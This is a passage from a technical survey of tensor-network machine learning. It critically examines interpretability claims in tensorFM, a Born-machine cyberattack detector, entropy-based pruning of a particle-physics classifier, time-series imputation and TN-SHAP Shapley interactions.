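Separate tensors also remove the need to arrange the features in a line. A factorisation machine needs 32 components for the 32 pairs whatever order the features are in, because its formula doesn't depend on their order. A chain needs far less, a bond dimension of 3, but only if someone finds an order that puts the two features of each pair side by side.

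The drawback is that the modeller has to guess the right limit on how many features can interact. A model limited to pairs cannot learn the six-feature products in the artificial task of Novikov and colleagues. Raising the limit soon produces too many weights to read. The 278 bird attributes form 38,503 pairs but 3.5 million triples.

Blondel and colleagues also proposed a compromise in their paper on higher-order machines. Each component of the model is a product $(1+p_1x_1)(1+p_2x_2)\cdots(1+p_mx_m)$, which contains interactions of every degree but uses only one number per feature. The model sums these components, which gives the full table of weights a CP form. It needs no limit on degree and no ordering of the features, but it ties the weights for different degrees together even more tightly than a general chain does.

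### Fields and interaction strengths in tensorFM

The columns of advertising data, called fields, often hold categories, such as the user's country, the advertiser or the type of device, and each possible value is a separate 0/1 feature. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Field-weighted Factorization Machines for Click-Through Rate Prediction in Display Advertising*, noticed that some fields interact much more strongly than others. Gender, for example, mattered more in combination with the advertiser than with the device. An ordinary factorisation machine uses the same vector for "male" in both cases, so the paper's model multiplies the dot product of two features' vectors by a learned weight for their pair of fields.

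Mazzetto, Khalili and colleagues (2026), in *tensorFM*, extend this idea to higher orders. Every value has a vector, called its embedding, and every group of fields has an interaction strength. For three fields, the contribution to the prediction is

$$S_{ijk}\,\langle a_i, a_j, a_k\rangle,$$

where $a_i$ is the embedding of the value that field $i$ takes in the current record. The bracket means multiplying the three vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The strengths for each order form a tensor, which the model stores in CP form without requiring symmetry. COMPAS, a set of American criminal-justice records, has 14 fields, so the third-order tensor has 2,744 entries. At rank three, it takes 126 numbers to store.

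The table gives test AUCs in per cent. Avazu and Criteo are advertising datasets, and the COMPAS task is to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years.

| Model | Avazu | Criteo | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 76.53 | 79.39 | 83.87 |
| Factorisation machine | 77.69 | 80.44 | 84.03 |
| Field-weighted machine | 77.28 | 80.87 | 84.24 |
| Higher-order factorisation machine | 77.91 | 80.67 | – |
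| tensorFM, best version shown | 77.77 | 80.94 | 85.29 |

tensorFM came first on Criteo, but on Avazu it lost to the higher-order factorisation machine, which has no learned field strengths. Its lead was largest on COMPAS, where the test set has only 879 records, so the size of that lead is uncertain. The best version there used triples at rank one, and adding a fourth order lowered the AUC to 84.44.

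Different sets of strengths can give the same predictions. For example, doubling every embedding in one field and halving each strength once for every time that field appears in it leaves all predictions unchanged. The six entries for age, sex and charge, one for each ordering, affect the predictions only through their sum. The tensor also has entries such as the one for age, age and charge, which belongs to the third order but involves only two fields.

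### Comparing learned interactions with the data

To check whether the learned interactions reflect the data, Mazzetto and colleagues multiplied each strength by the matching product of embeddings, which removes the ambiguity of scale, and averaged the absolute values over the training records. They compared the results with mutual information, which measures how much knowing the values of a group of fields reduces uncertainty about the label. The correlation on COMPAS was 0.40. The two lists of the 36 strongest triplets had more than 40 per cent of their entries in common. Two random lists would share about 10 per cent, since there are 364 triplets of different fields.

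The agreement is evidence that the strengths are not arbitrary, but it cannot establish that the fields interact. Suppose the label equals $x_1$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The pair then has a mutual information of one bit with the label, although $x_2$ has no effect on the label. If the label is $x_1x_2$, which is an interaction, the pair has only 0.81 bits. A single informative field therefore raises the score of every group that contains it. The learned strengths can have the same fault, because a third-order term can vary with one field and stay constant in the other two. Centring the effects, as Lengerich and colleagues do, would separate the orders before any comparison.

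Using the training data for both measures adds another problem. COMPAS has 204 values in 14 fields, so three fields of average size have about 3,100 combinations, and the training set has only 4,098 records. Many combinations must be rare, and one that occurs only once appears to determine its label perfectly. This inflates the mutual information of fields with many values. A model that overfits the same rare combinations could match the mutual information for that reason alone.

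Agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy. Pan and colleagues had already made the same comparison for pairs of fields on advertising data. Their test included a field-aware machine, which gives each feature a different vector for every other field.

| Model | Correlation with mutual information | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Factorisation machine | −0.12 | 0.858 |
| Field-aware machine | 0.15 | 0.862 |
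| Field-weighted machine | 0.43 | 0.861 |

The field-aware machine predicted slightly better than the field-weighted one, although its interactions agreed far less with mutual information.

Artificial data allow a more direct check because the true interactions are known. Mazzetto and colleagues gave each combination of values in three fields a random label and hid these fields among 97 others. tensorFM reached an AUC of 0.689, against 0.650 for a field-weighted factorisation machine and 0.580 for an ordinary one. They take this as evidence that tensorFM recovers the underlying interactions better, but AUC measures only prediction. One could test their claim by ranking all 161,700 triplets of fields by learned strength and checking whether the true triplet came first.

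## Entropy and mutual information in a cyberattack detector

Because tensorFM predicts only a label, Mazzetto and colleagues had to estimate mutual information from the data to compare it with their model's interactions. A tensor network that models the probability of a whole record can be used to calculate mutual information directly. Aizpurua, Palmer and Orús (2024) built one to detect cyberattacks in *Tensor Networks for Explainable Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, and they say it offers an "unprecedented level of transparency and interpretability". All three have posts at Multiverse Computing, which sells products based on tensor networks, so they have a commercial interest in this claim.

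### Probabilities from a chain

The detector is a Born machine, like the models of Ran and Su. Its chain gives each record $v$ a number $\Psi(v)$, called the amplitude, which may be negative and whose square is the record's probability:

$$P(v) = |\Psi(v)|^2.$$

Contracting the chain with itself gives the total, so one can rescale the probabilities to add up to one.

Training uses only records of normal activity. It minimises the average negative log-likelihood of the $N$ training records,

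$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln P(v_n).$$

The total probability is fixed, so raising the probability of the training records lowers that of everything else. The method improves two neighbouring cores at a time, much as Stoudenmire and Schwab did with their image classifier. The trained detector scores each new event as $-\ln P(v)$ and flags it as an anomaly if the score exceeds a threshold. Some anomalies are harmless, such as a rare system reboot.

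To find out about one feature, we contract the chain with a copy of itself over all the other features. This leaves a small matrix, the feature's reduced density matrix $\rho$. Suppose there are just two features, each 0 or 1, which are always equal and take either value half of the time. We can write their amplitudes as a matrix $M$, with the first feature in the rows and the second in the columns:

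$$M = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad \rho = MM^\top = \begin{bmatrix}\tfrac12&0\\0&\tfrac12\end{bmatrix}.$$

The diagonal of $\rho$ holds the marginal probabilities of the first feature, here ½ and ½. If we leave two features open, the diagonal holds their joint probabilities. To condition on a known value, we fix that value in the chain, contract, and rescale the result.

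The off-diagonal entries of $\rho$ have no counterpart in a table of marginal probabilities. Bradley, Stoudenmire and Terilla (2019), in *Modeling Sequences with Quantum States*, explain them for sequences cut into a beginning and an ending. If every amplitude is the positive square root of a probability, the entry for two beginnings is large when both are common and tend to have the same endings. In the example, 0 and 1 never have the same partner, so their off-diagonal entry is zero. If the two features were independent, 0 and 1 would have the same partners equally often, and all four entries of $\rho$ would be ½.

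The von Neumann entropy condenses the matrix into one number. It is the Shannon entropy of the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$S(\rho) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log_2 \lambda_i.$$

For the two equal features, the eigenvalues are ½ and ½ and the entropy is 1 bit. For the two independent ones, they are 1 and 0 and the entropy is zero. Aizpurua and colleagues therefore use a feature's entropy to measure how strongly it depends on all the others. For a pair of features $A$ and $B$, they calculate

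$$I(A;B) = S(\rho_A) + S(\rho_B) - S(\rho_{AB})$$

and present the result as the mutual information between them.

### Finding attacks in five days of logs

The security company CounterCraft supplied five days of logs containing 674,704 events, of which 1,007 belonged to reported incidents. An event records details such as which program ran, which program started it, under which user, and with what outcome. The researchers encoded these details as 23 numerical features. They trained the chain on the earliest 70 per cent of the normal events and tested it on the remaining normal events and all the incident events. They chose a bond dimension of about 120 because going beyond 150 improved the results little and made training much slower.

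On average, the detector flagged 83.5 per cent of the incident events and 1.39 per cent of the normal ones. It detected every type of attack in the data. Aizpurua and colleagues conclude that it rivals autoencoders and other neural networks, but note that autoencoders are faster to train.

They also report a precision of 92.3 per cent. Precision normally means the share of flagged events that are real attacks, and this value is too high to be consistent with the other figures. The test data contained about 202,000 normal events, so a false-positive rate of 1.39 per cent gives roughly 2,800 false alarms. Detecting 83.5 per cent of the incident events gives about 840 correct alarms. The precision would then be $840/3{,}640$, or about 23 per cent.

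Averaging over days doesn't explain the gap. The fifth day had 822 of the 1,007 incident events, and even on that day the same rates would give a precision of only about 46 per cent. A precision of 92.3 per cent with 840 correct alarms allows only about 70 false ones, a false-alarm rate of 0.03 per cent. Aizpurua and colleagues may have used another threshold or another definition of precision for this figure, but they specify neither.

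Labels may also have influenced the detector, although the paper describes it as unsupervised. One data preparation step selects features by their correlation with attack labels, if labels are available. The paper also derives a tag that matches events to known attack techniques. If that tag was among the 23 features, some events were already marked as suspicious when they reached the detector.

In *Explaining Anomalies with Tensor Networks*, Hohenfeld, Beuerle and Mounzer (2025) tested the method on three public datasets of heartbeats, satellite images and emails. They extended it to continuous values by giving each feature a vector of polynomials, and also trained tree-shaped networks. The table shows the AUC on data held out from training.

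| Model | Heartbeats | Satellite images | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix product state | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Tree network | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Support vector machine | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Isolation forest | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Autoencoder | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The tensor networks were competitive on all three datasets, but the isolation forest, a simple method based on random decision trees, was clearly better on the emails. The tensor networks also had 1.5 to 2.5 times as many parameters as the autoencoder, and Hohenfeld and colleagues chose small datasets because training took so much computation.

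### Explaining an alert

Conditional probabilities are among the most useful things to read from such a model. Aizpurua and colleagues use feature 1, which can take eleven values, as an example. The table shows how the probabilities of four of those values change when feature 21 is known to be 0.

| Value of feature 1 | Probability | Probability if feature 21 is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
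| 1 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.036 |
| 6 | 0.099 | 0.009 |

With so many events, an analyst could get nearly the same table by counting. The model is more useful when the analyst wants to fix ten or twenty features at once. Few or no past events will match all of them, but the chain can still calculate an answer.

To explain why the detector flagged an event, Aizpurua and colleagues look for features whose values have a low probability. They justify this by writing the probability of an event as a product over its features:

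$$P(v) = \prod_{i} P_i(v_i).$$

This formula holds only if the features are independent. For the earlier example of two features that are always equal, it gives each of the four combinations a probability of ¼, but 00 and 11 each have a probability of ½, and 01 and 10 never occur. The event 01 would be as anomalous as an event can be, yet each of its values is ordinary, so a list of single-feature probabilities would not explain the alert.

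The conditional example contradicts the formula too. Value 6 of feature 1 has a probability of 0.099 overall but only 0.009 when feature 21 is 0. Multiplying the two single-feature probabilities therefore gives this combination eleven times its probability in the model.

There is a correct product, which uses conditional probabilities:

$$P(v) = P(v_1)\,P(v_2 \mid v_1)\,P(v_3 \mid v_1, v_2)\cdots$$

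A chain can calculate each factor exactly. For the event 01, the factors are ½ and 0, so we blame the second feature. If we start with the second feature instead, we blame the first. Such an explanation therefore depends on the order of the features, a problem that Shapley values address by averaging over all orders.

Hohenfeld and colleagues fixed the normal features of a flagged email in the data and calculated the model's expected value for one of the unusual features. The expected value was also outside that feature's usual range, so a value can be rare in general and still be consistent with the rest of the record. They advise using marginal and conditional probabilities together.

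### What separated attacks from normal events

Aizpurua and colleagues used the product formula to compare normal events with attacks. Some features differed strikingly in the average probability of their values.

| Feature | Normal events | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Path of the parent program | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| User | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| File name of the parent program | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| All 23 features multiplied together | $2.14 \times 10^{-10}$ | $6.06 \times 10^{-18}$ |

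These differences could help an analyst, but multiplying them counts some of the evidence twice. A program's path normally ends in its file name, so an unusual path and an unusual name are often the same piece of evidence. If the path determines the name, each event's name must also be at least as probable as its path, but for normal events the average probability is 0.26 for the name and 0.87 for the path. The encoding must therefore have changed what these columns contain, and an analyst would need to know how before acting on an explanation.

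The products in the last row differ by a factor of about 35 million, which Aizpurua and colleagues give as the reason the model can tell attacks from normal events. But these products ignore every dependence between features, so a plain table of how often each value occurs might also separate the two groups this well. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the detector needed a tensor network.

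They also list a mean score of 9.669 for normal events and 17.217 for attacks. These are the negative base-10 logarithms of the average probabilities, not averages of the events' scores. The two can differ widely because a few likely events dominate an average probability. For two events with probabilities of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-10}$, the negative logarithm of the average probability is 4.3, but the average of the scores is 7.

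Aizpurua and colleagues also found that the model's probabilities for single features often differed from the observed frequencies, especially for features with high entropy. They attribute this to correlations between features, but correlations do not change a marginal probability, which is how often a value occurs overall. For example, two features that are always equal can each still be 0 half of the time. If the frequencies come from the training data, a difference means that the model has not fitted them exactly. The pattern would then suggest that the fit was worst for the features that depend most on others, where a chain should have the greatest advantage over simple counting.

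### Quantum and classical mutual information

The mutual information that statisticians use depends only on probabilities:

$$I_c(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

The classical formula for mutual information and the formula with von Neumann entropies define different quantities, although Aizpurua and colleagues write that the first can be "rewritten" as the second. Von Neumann entropies also depend on the off-diagonal entries of the density matrices, so the quantum mutual information can be high when the classical one is zero.

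Suppose two features are independent, with 0 and 1 equally likely. All four combinations then have a probability of ¼, so each amplitude must be ½ or −½. If all four are positive, the matrix of amplitudes and the density matrix of the first feature are

$$M = \frac12\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad \rho = \begin{bmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{bmatrix},$$

and the entropy is zero. If the amplitude of 11 is negative instead, they become

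$$M = \frac12\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{bmatrix},\qquad \rho = \begin{bmatrix}\tfrac12&0\\0&\tfrac12\end{bmatrix},$$

and the entropy is 1 bit. The probabilities are exactly the same in both cases.

These two models have the same likelihood, since it depends only on squared amplitudes. Cheng, Chen and Wang (2017), in *Information Perspective to Probabilistic Modeling*, note that such signs are irrelevant to modelling the data, and Kappen (2018), in *Learning quantum models from quantum or classical data*, shows that for complex amplitudes there are infinitely many choices. A small bond dimension favours the all-positive model, which needs a bond dimension of one instead of two, but a detector with bond dimensions of 120 can represent either. Its entropies may therefore depend partly on the random numbers used to initialise training.

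Requiring every amplitude to be the positive square root of its probability, as Bradley and colleagues do, removes this ambiguity. The entropy then depends only on the distribution, but quantum and classical mutual information still differ. An example is a set of three binary features that always contains an even number of 1s. The possible records are 000, 011, 101 and 110, each with a probability of ¼ and an amplitude of ½. Any two of the features take all four combinations of values with equal probability, so they are independent and their classical mutual information is zero.

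The density matrix of a single feature has eigenvalues ½ and ½, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. For the first two features together, the density matrix is

$$\rho_{AB} = \frac14\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0&1\\0&1&1&0\\0&1&1&0\\1&0&0&1\end{bmatrix},$$

with rows and columns in the order 00, 01, 10, 11. The entries off the diagonal link 00 with 11, and 01 with 10, because in each case both combinations require the same third value. The eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, so the entropy is again 1 bit. The quantum mutual information of the pair is therefore $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ bit.

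| Features | Classical, per pair | Quantum, per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent, all amplitudes positive | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Two independent, one amplitude negative | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Two always equal | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Three with an even number of 1s | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Any two of the three features determine the third, but a heat map of the classical values would be blank, and the quantum map would show three strongly related pairs where none exist. Neither map would show that the dependence involves all three features at once. That dependence appears in the classical mutual information between one feature and the other two taken together, which is 1 bit.

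Kappen proved that the quantum mutual information is never lower than the classical one, and the argument also works for two features within a larger model. If a cell of the heat map is close to zero, the two features are therefore nearly independent in the model. If the value is high, the features may depend on each other, they may be linked through a third feature, or the signs of the amplitudes may have raised the quantum value.

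In the cyberattack detector, features 2, 9 and 15 had entropies below 0.2, and Aizpurua and colleagues are right to conclude that these features depend little on the others. But they cannot conclude from high entropies alone that features 8, 12, 14 and 20 depend strongly on the others. A feature with low entropy can still be important. Feature 2, the path of the parent program, was one of the best at distinguishing attacks from normal events. Its value had an average probability of 0.87 in normal events, so it rarely varied, and a feature that rarely varies always has low entropy.

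The classical mutual information between two features is no harder to get from a chain than the quantum version, because the diagonal of $\rho_{AB}$ already holds the joint probabilities that the standard formula needs. The quantum version is better for choosing the order of features in the chain, though, because the size of a bond limits the entanglement entropy across it. Aizpurua and colleagues suggest putting features with high mutual information next to each other so that smaller bonds are enough.

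### Comparing the readings with data

Hohenfeld and colleagues made one of the few comparisons between a heat map from a trained model and mutual information estimated directly from data. Their satellite records describe patches of nine pixels in four colour bands, so the 36 features should show a regular pattern, and they did in the maps from both the chain and the tree. Estimates from the normal records alone showed the same pattern less sharply, while estimates from the training data, 5 per cent of which were anomalies, did not show it. The networks had apparently learned the structure of the normal records despite the anomalies. Because they rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1, Hohenfeld and colleagues' comparison supports the pattern of the quantum values but not their sizes.

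Other work relies on the quantum quantities without such a comparison. *SMT-AD* (2026) also derives mutual information from entanglement entropies, in a detector tested on credit-card fraud. *A Tensor Network Framework for Interpretable Graph Analysis of Brain Networks* reports that all 30 brain measurements in its classifiers had similarly high entropies, and interprets this as support for the choice of measurements. But a chain of random cores with large bonds also has high entropies nearly everywhere, so the result doesn't show that training used every measurement.

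The same paper uses the chain's pairwise correlations to score how central each brain region is. These scores varied less than Shapley values across 15 random splits of the data. Stability is useful, but a stable measure can still fail to reflect the disease, and the classifiers themselves were right only about two-thirds of the time.

### Pruning a top-quark classifier

Entropy may help make a model smaller even if it is hard to interpret. In *Quantum-inspired event reconstruction with Tensor Networks*, Araz and Spannowsky (2021) trained a chain to recognise top quarks in simulated particle collisions. They represented each collision as a 10-by-10-pixel image of where particles had deposited energy. With bond dimensions of at most 20, the chain's AUC was within 0.62 per cent of a convolutional neural network's.

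They then calculated the entropy at every bond. It stayed almost constant over stretches of about ten pixels, mostly near the edges of the image, and changed near the centre, where most of the energy was. They reasoned that a pixel adds little if the entropy hardly changes from one side of it to the other. They grouped neighbouring pixels whose entropies differed by less than 0.2 per cent, kept only the pixel with the highest entropy in each group, and discarded small singular values. This left 54 of the 100 pixels and cut the parameters from 390,500 to 43,410. Another 50 rounds of training shrank the chain to 34,160 parameters, and it then performed almost as well as the original.

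The retrained chain is good evidence that the other 46 pixels were unnecessary for the task, but the reasoning behind the selection is weaker. In the example with an even number of 1s, the entropy is 1 bit at both bonds, so the rule would put the features in one group and keep only one of them, losing all the structure in the data. The rule worked on the collision images, perhaps because pixels near the edges are usually empty. Comparing it with simply removing the emptiest pixels would show whether the entropies contributed anything more.

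Araz and Spannowsky also found that the entropies depend on the training method. They compared a method that updates two cores at a time with ordinary gradient descent, which updates all the cores together. The two classifiers performed about equally well. With the pairwise method, entropy peaked at the centre of the image, and some pixels had correlations of up to 0.8, positive or negative. With gradient descent, the entropies were higher and no pixels were significantly correlated. Arranging the pixels by columns instead of rows also changed the pattern.

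They regard the pairwise method as easier to interpret because its entropies follow the geometry of the images. But classifiers of nearly the same quality give two different answers about which pixels are related. The entropies and correlations therefore describe one trained network, and showing that they also describe the collisions requires other evidence.

### Predicting missing values in time series

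Conditional probabilities are easier to check, because one can hide some values and see how well the model predicts them. Moore, Stackhouse and colleagues (2025) did this in *Using matrix-product states for time-series machine learning*, with chains that have one core for each point in time. Like the detector, their model is a Born machine trained by maximising the likelihood. To fill a gap, it fixes the known values, calculates the distribution of the first missing value, and fixes that value at the median before moving on to the next.

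One dataset contained the hourly electricity demand of an Italian town, with 67 days for training and 1,029 for testing. Another contained heartbeats. Moore and colleagues removed between 5 and 95 per cent of the values in each series and compared the chain with four other methods, two of them neural networks. The chain had the lowest error at every level for heartbeats and at almost every level for electricity demand. The results were mixed for the brightness of stars, where a method based on matrix factorisation did better than the chain on one type of star unless at least 85 per cent of the values were missing.

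Moore and colleagues then used entropy to find which hours matter most for electricity demand. They fixed the hours of a day in order and calculated the von Neumann entropies of the remaining hours after each step. Their average fell sharply after hours 1, 2, 8 and 18. They concluded that demand at these hours is crucial for determining the rest of the day, and that entropy can be a proxy for the remaining uncertainty.

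However, von Neumann entropy can fail completely as a measure of uncertainty, because it measures how entangled an hour is with the other unknown hours. Once 23 hours are fixed, the last one has nothing left to be entangled with, so its entropy is zero even if its value is still very uncertain under the model. Similarly, the two independent features with positive amplitudes have zero entropy from the start, although each value is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Some of the decline over the day is therefore built into the measure. The sharp drops may still be informative, but they also depend on the order in which the hours are fixed. For example, this analysis measures the effect of hour 8 when hours 1 to 7 are already known.

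The spread of the conditional distribution measures uncertainty directly, and Moore and colleagues already use it to put error bands around their predictions. They also drew sample days from the model after fixing the first 4, 12 and 18 hours. The samples became visibly more alike as more hours were fixed, especially in the evening. People who know no quantum physics can read a plot of these samples and compare it with what happened on the actual day.

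In a final experiment, Moore and colleagues trained the chain on noisy, gently rising sine waves that started at one of eight points in their cycle, then used it to fill gaps in waves that started anywhere in the cycle. Near the eight training points, its errors were as small as the noise allowed. Between them, the errors grew. A method that copies the most similar training example showed much the same pattern, but with larger errors. The chain had not learned that a wave can start at any point, so its exact probabilities described the eight kinds of wave in its training data rather than the rule that produced them.

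## Shapley interactions computed from a tensor network

When conditional probabilities were used to explain an alert from the cyberattack detector, the explanation depended on which feature came first. Lloyd Shapley addressed a similar problem in game theory in 1953, when he proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. His method adds the players one at a time, credits each with the resulting change in winnings, and averages that credit over every possible order. To explain a prediction, researchers treat the features as the players. A tensor network can then calculate the average without going through the orders one by one.

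### From orders to subsets

Take the function $f = x_1 + 2x_1x_2 + 3x_1x_2x_3$ at the input $(1,1,1)$, and let an absent feature have the value 0. If the features are added in the order $x_1, x_2, x_3$, the output rises from 0 to 1, then 3, then 6, so their credits are 1, 2 and 3. In the reverse order, the output stays at 0 until $x_1$ is added last, so $x_1$ gets all 6 units of credit.

The credit for a feature depends only on which features are already present. Game theorists call such a set a coalition. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present, the Shapley value of feature $i$ among $n$ features is

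$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where the sum runs over all coalitions without $i$. The weights depend only on the size of the coalition, so we can group the changes by size. For $x_1$ they are as follows.

| Features already present | Change when $x_1$ joins | Total | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| One | 3 with $x_2$, 1 with $x_3$ | 4 | 1/6 |
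| Two | 6 | 6 | 1/3 |

The Shapley value of $x_1$ is therefore $\tfrac13 + \tfrac46 + \tfrac63 = 3$. The values of $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 2 and 1, and the three values add up to the output of 6. If we already know the interaction weights, we can get the Shapley values more quickly by dividing each product's weight equally among its features, so $x_1$ gets $1 + \tfrac22 + \tfrac33 = 3$.

The Shapley interaction index applies the same averaging to joint effects. For a pair, the quantity to average is

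$$v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) + v(S).$$

The joint effect of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 2 without $x_3$ and 5 with it, so their interaction is the average, 3.5. The same calculation applies to larger groups, where each joint effect of $k$ features combines $2^k$ outputs.

Without any knowledge of the model's structure, an exact calculation needs the model's output for all $2^n$ coalitions, which is 1,024 outputs for ten features and over a million for twenty. Sampling methods run the model on some of the coalitions and estimate the averages from those outputs.

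### How TN-SHAP works

*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) proposed TN-SHAP, which fits a tensor network, called a surrogate, to a trained model and calculates the network's Shapley values instead of the model's. The surrogate turns each feature into a vector $[\psi(x_r), 1]$, where $\psi(x_r)$ can be the feature itself or a learned function of it, and its output is linear in each of these vectors. The constant 1, called the bias channel, lets a term leave the feature out, as in an exponential machine.

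To remove features gradually, the method multiplies a feature's vector by a matrix called a selector:

$$\begin{bmatrix} t & 0 \\ 0 & 1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} \psi(x_r) \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} t\,\psi(x_r) \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

At $t = 1$ the feature is fully present, and at $t = 0$ only the bias channel remains. In the example, with $\psi(x) = x$, we compare the output with and without $x_1$ while the other two features are at $t$:

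$$f(1,t,t) - f(0,t,t) = 1 + 2t + 3t^2.$$

These coefficients are the interaction weights sorted by degree. To get the totals 1, 4 and 6 from the table, Heidari and colleagues also multiply the bias channel by $t+1$. The vector is then $t\,[\psi(x_r), 1] + [0, 1]$, which is $t$ times the present version plus the absent version. Multiplying out produces every coalition of the other features once, with one factor of $t$ for each feature in it. In the example, each absent feature now contributes $1+t$ instead of 1:

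$$(1+t)^2 + 2t(1+t) + 3t^2 = 1 + 4t + 6t^2.$$

For a large network, a computer can only evaluate this polynomial at chosen values of $t$, so it has to recover the coefficients by interpolation. At $t = 0$, $\tfrac12$ and 1, the values are 1, 4.5 and 11, and the only quadratic through those points has coefficients 1, 4 and 6. With $n$ features the polynomial has degree at most $n-1$, so $n$ values of $t$ are enough.

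The pseudocode in the paper leaves out the factor $t+1$, although the main formula and the proof include it. Anyone who followed the pseudocode literally would apply the weights $\tfrac13, \tfrac16, \tfrac13$ to 1, 2 and 3, and get $\tfrac53$ instead of 3. The plain selector does give the right answer if we integrate its polynomial, by a result that Guillermo Owen published in 1972:

$$\int_0^1 (1 + 2t + 3t^2)\,dt = 3.$$

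The integral also avoids a numerical problem. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, point out that recovering the coefficients of a high-degree polynomial can greatly magnify small errors. They calculate the integral directly as a weighted sum of the polynomial's values at about $n/2$ carefully chosen points. The example needs two points, $t \approx 0.211$ and $0.789$. The polynomial is about 1.557 and 4.443 there, and the integral is the average of these values, 3.

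TN-SHAP needs $2n$ contractions for one Shapley value, or 20 for ten features. An interaction among $k$ features takes $2^k(n-k+1)$ contractions, which Heidari and colleagues reduce to $n-k+1$ by subtracting the absent vector from the present one before contracting. Each interaction therefore takes little computation, but someone still has to choose which interactions to examine, as with the weights of a chain.

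### Results on the Diabetes data

The most detailed test used the Diabetes dataset, with ten measurements for each of 442 patients. Heidari and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how far the disease would progress, then fitted a tree-shaped surrogate with a bond dimension of 16 to about 250 of its outputs. Some of these outputs were for random inputs close to a patient's data, and the rest were for inputs scaled by the selectors. For comparison, they calculated exact values from all coalitions and ran KernelSHAP-IQ, a sampling method.

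The table shows the average cosine similarity to the exact values, which is 1 if two lists of scores are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. Times are per patient.

| Order | TN-SHAP | Sampling, 100 queries | Sampling, 1,000 queries | Time, TN-SHAP | Time, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single features | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 2.8 ms | 635 ms |
| Pairs | 0.637 | 0.498 | 0.633 | 3.9 ms | 633 ms |
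| Triples | 0.143 | 0.085 | 0.175 | 5.1 ms | 738 ms |

TN-SHAP's times exclude fitting the surrogate, which takes roughly six seconds in total, or 65 milliseconds per patient when spread over the 89 test patients. The method therefore saves time only if many similar patients need explanations.

TN-SHAP's scores are very good for single features, rough for pairs and useless for triples. A third method, permutation sampling, evidently returned zero for every triple when its budget was too small, since its cosine similarity was exactly 0 for all patients. Its mean squared error was $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$, lower than TN-SHAP's $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$, so assuming that no triple interacts would have been more accurate than using the surrogate's scores. For pairs, the surrogate was more accurate than assuming no interactions, with an error of 3.8 against 6.0.

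Heidari and colleagues write that a learned curve for each feature made the interactions considerably more accurate. Their Diabetes results support this less clearly. The cosine similarity for pairs was about 0.71 with no learned curve, 0.67 with one curve per feature, 0.53 with two, 0.79 with four and 0.66 with eight.

They also tried larger artificial problems in which only a tenth of the features mattered. With 100 features and 1,000 queries, a chain-shaped surrogate identified 76 to 98 per cent of the ten relevant features, depending on the function. This tested single-feature scores and left open the harder question of which features interact.

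### Exact for the surrogate only

TN-SHAP calculates the surrogate's Shapley values exactly, apart from rounding, but the user wants those of the original model. Heidari and colleagues proved that if the surrogate's output is within $\varepsilon$ of the model's for every coalition, each Shapley value is within $2\varepsilon$ of the model's. Each interaction of $k$ features is within $2^k\varepsilon$, which is $4\varepsilon$ for pairs and $8\varepsilon$ for triples.

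The running example shows that the errors can be this large. When the features are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the triple's centred effect, $3(x_1-\tfrac12)(x_2-\tfrac12)(x_3-\tfrac12)$, accounts for only 3.5 per cent of the variance. A surrogate that missed just this effect would reproduce 96.5 per cent of the variance across the eight coalitions, and its output would be off by at most 0.375. Its Shapley value for $x_1$ would be 2.75 instead of 3, and its pairwise interactions would be exact. But its three-way interaction would be 0 instead of 3, an error of exactly $8 \times 0.375$.

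A good overall fit is therefore weak evidence about high-order interactions. Users also cannot normally check the condition behind the bound, because it covers all $2^n$ coalitions.

Heidari and colleagues fitted small trees to a known function to see how the bond dimension affects accuracy. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that the surrogate reproduced.

| Bond dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
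|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function's output | 0.704 | 0.797 | 0.860 | 0.978 | 0.999 |
| Single features | 0.895 | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Pairs | 0.853 | 0.903 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Triples | 0.731 | 0.736 | 0.911 | 0.990 | 1.000 |

In this experiment, low bond dimensions lost third-order effects first, but the pattern did not hold across ten random starts. At bond dimension 2, the average $R^2$ was 0.80 for single features, 0.79 for pairs and 0.87 for triples, with large differences between runs. For another function, with freely chosen interactions, single features scored worst, partly because their true values hardly varied, which makes $R^2$ unreliable.

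Another reason for caution is that the functions had only four inputs. The widest cut in the tree separates two inputs from the other two, so the matrix at that cut is 4 by 4 and a bond dimension of 4 can represent any such function exactly. The errors in the table at bond dimensions 4 and 5 must therefore have come from imperfect training. In the repeated runs, a bond dimension of 4 gave an average $R^2$ of 0.998 for the output.

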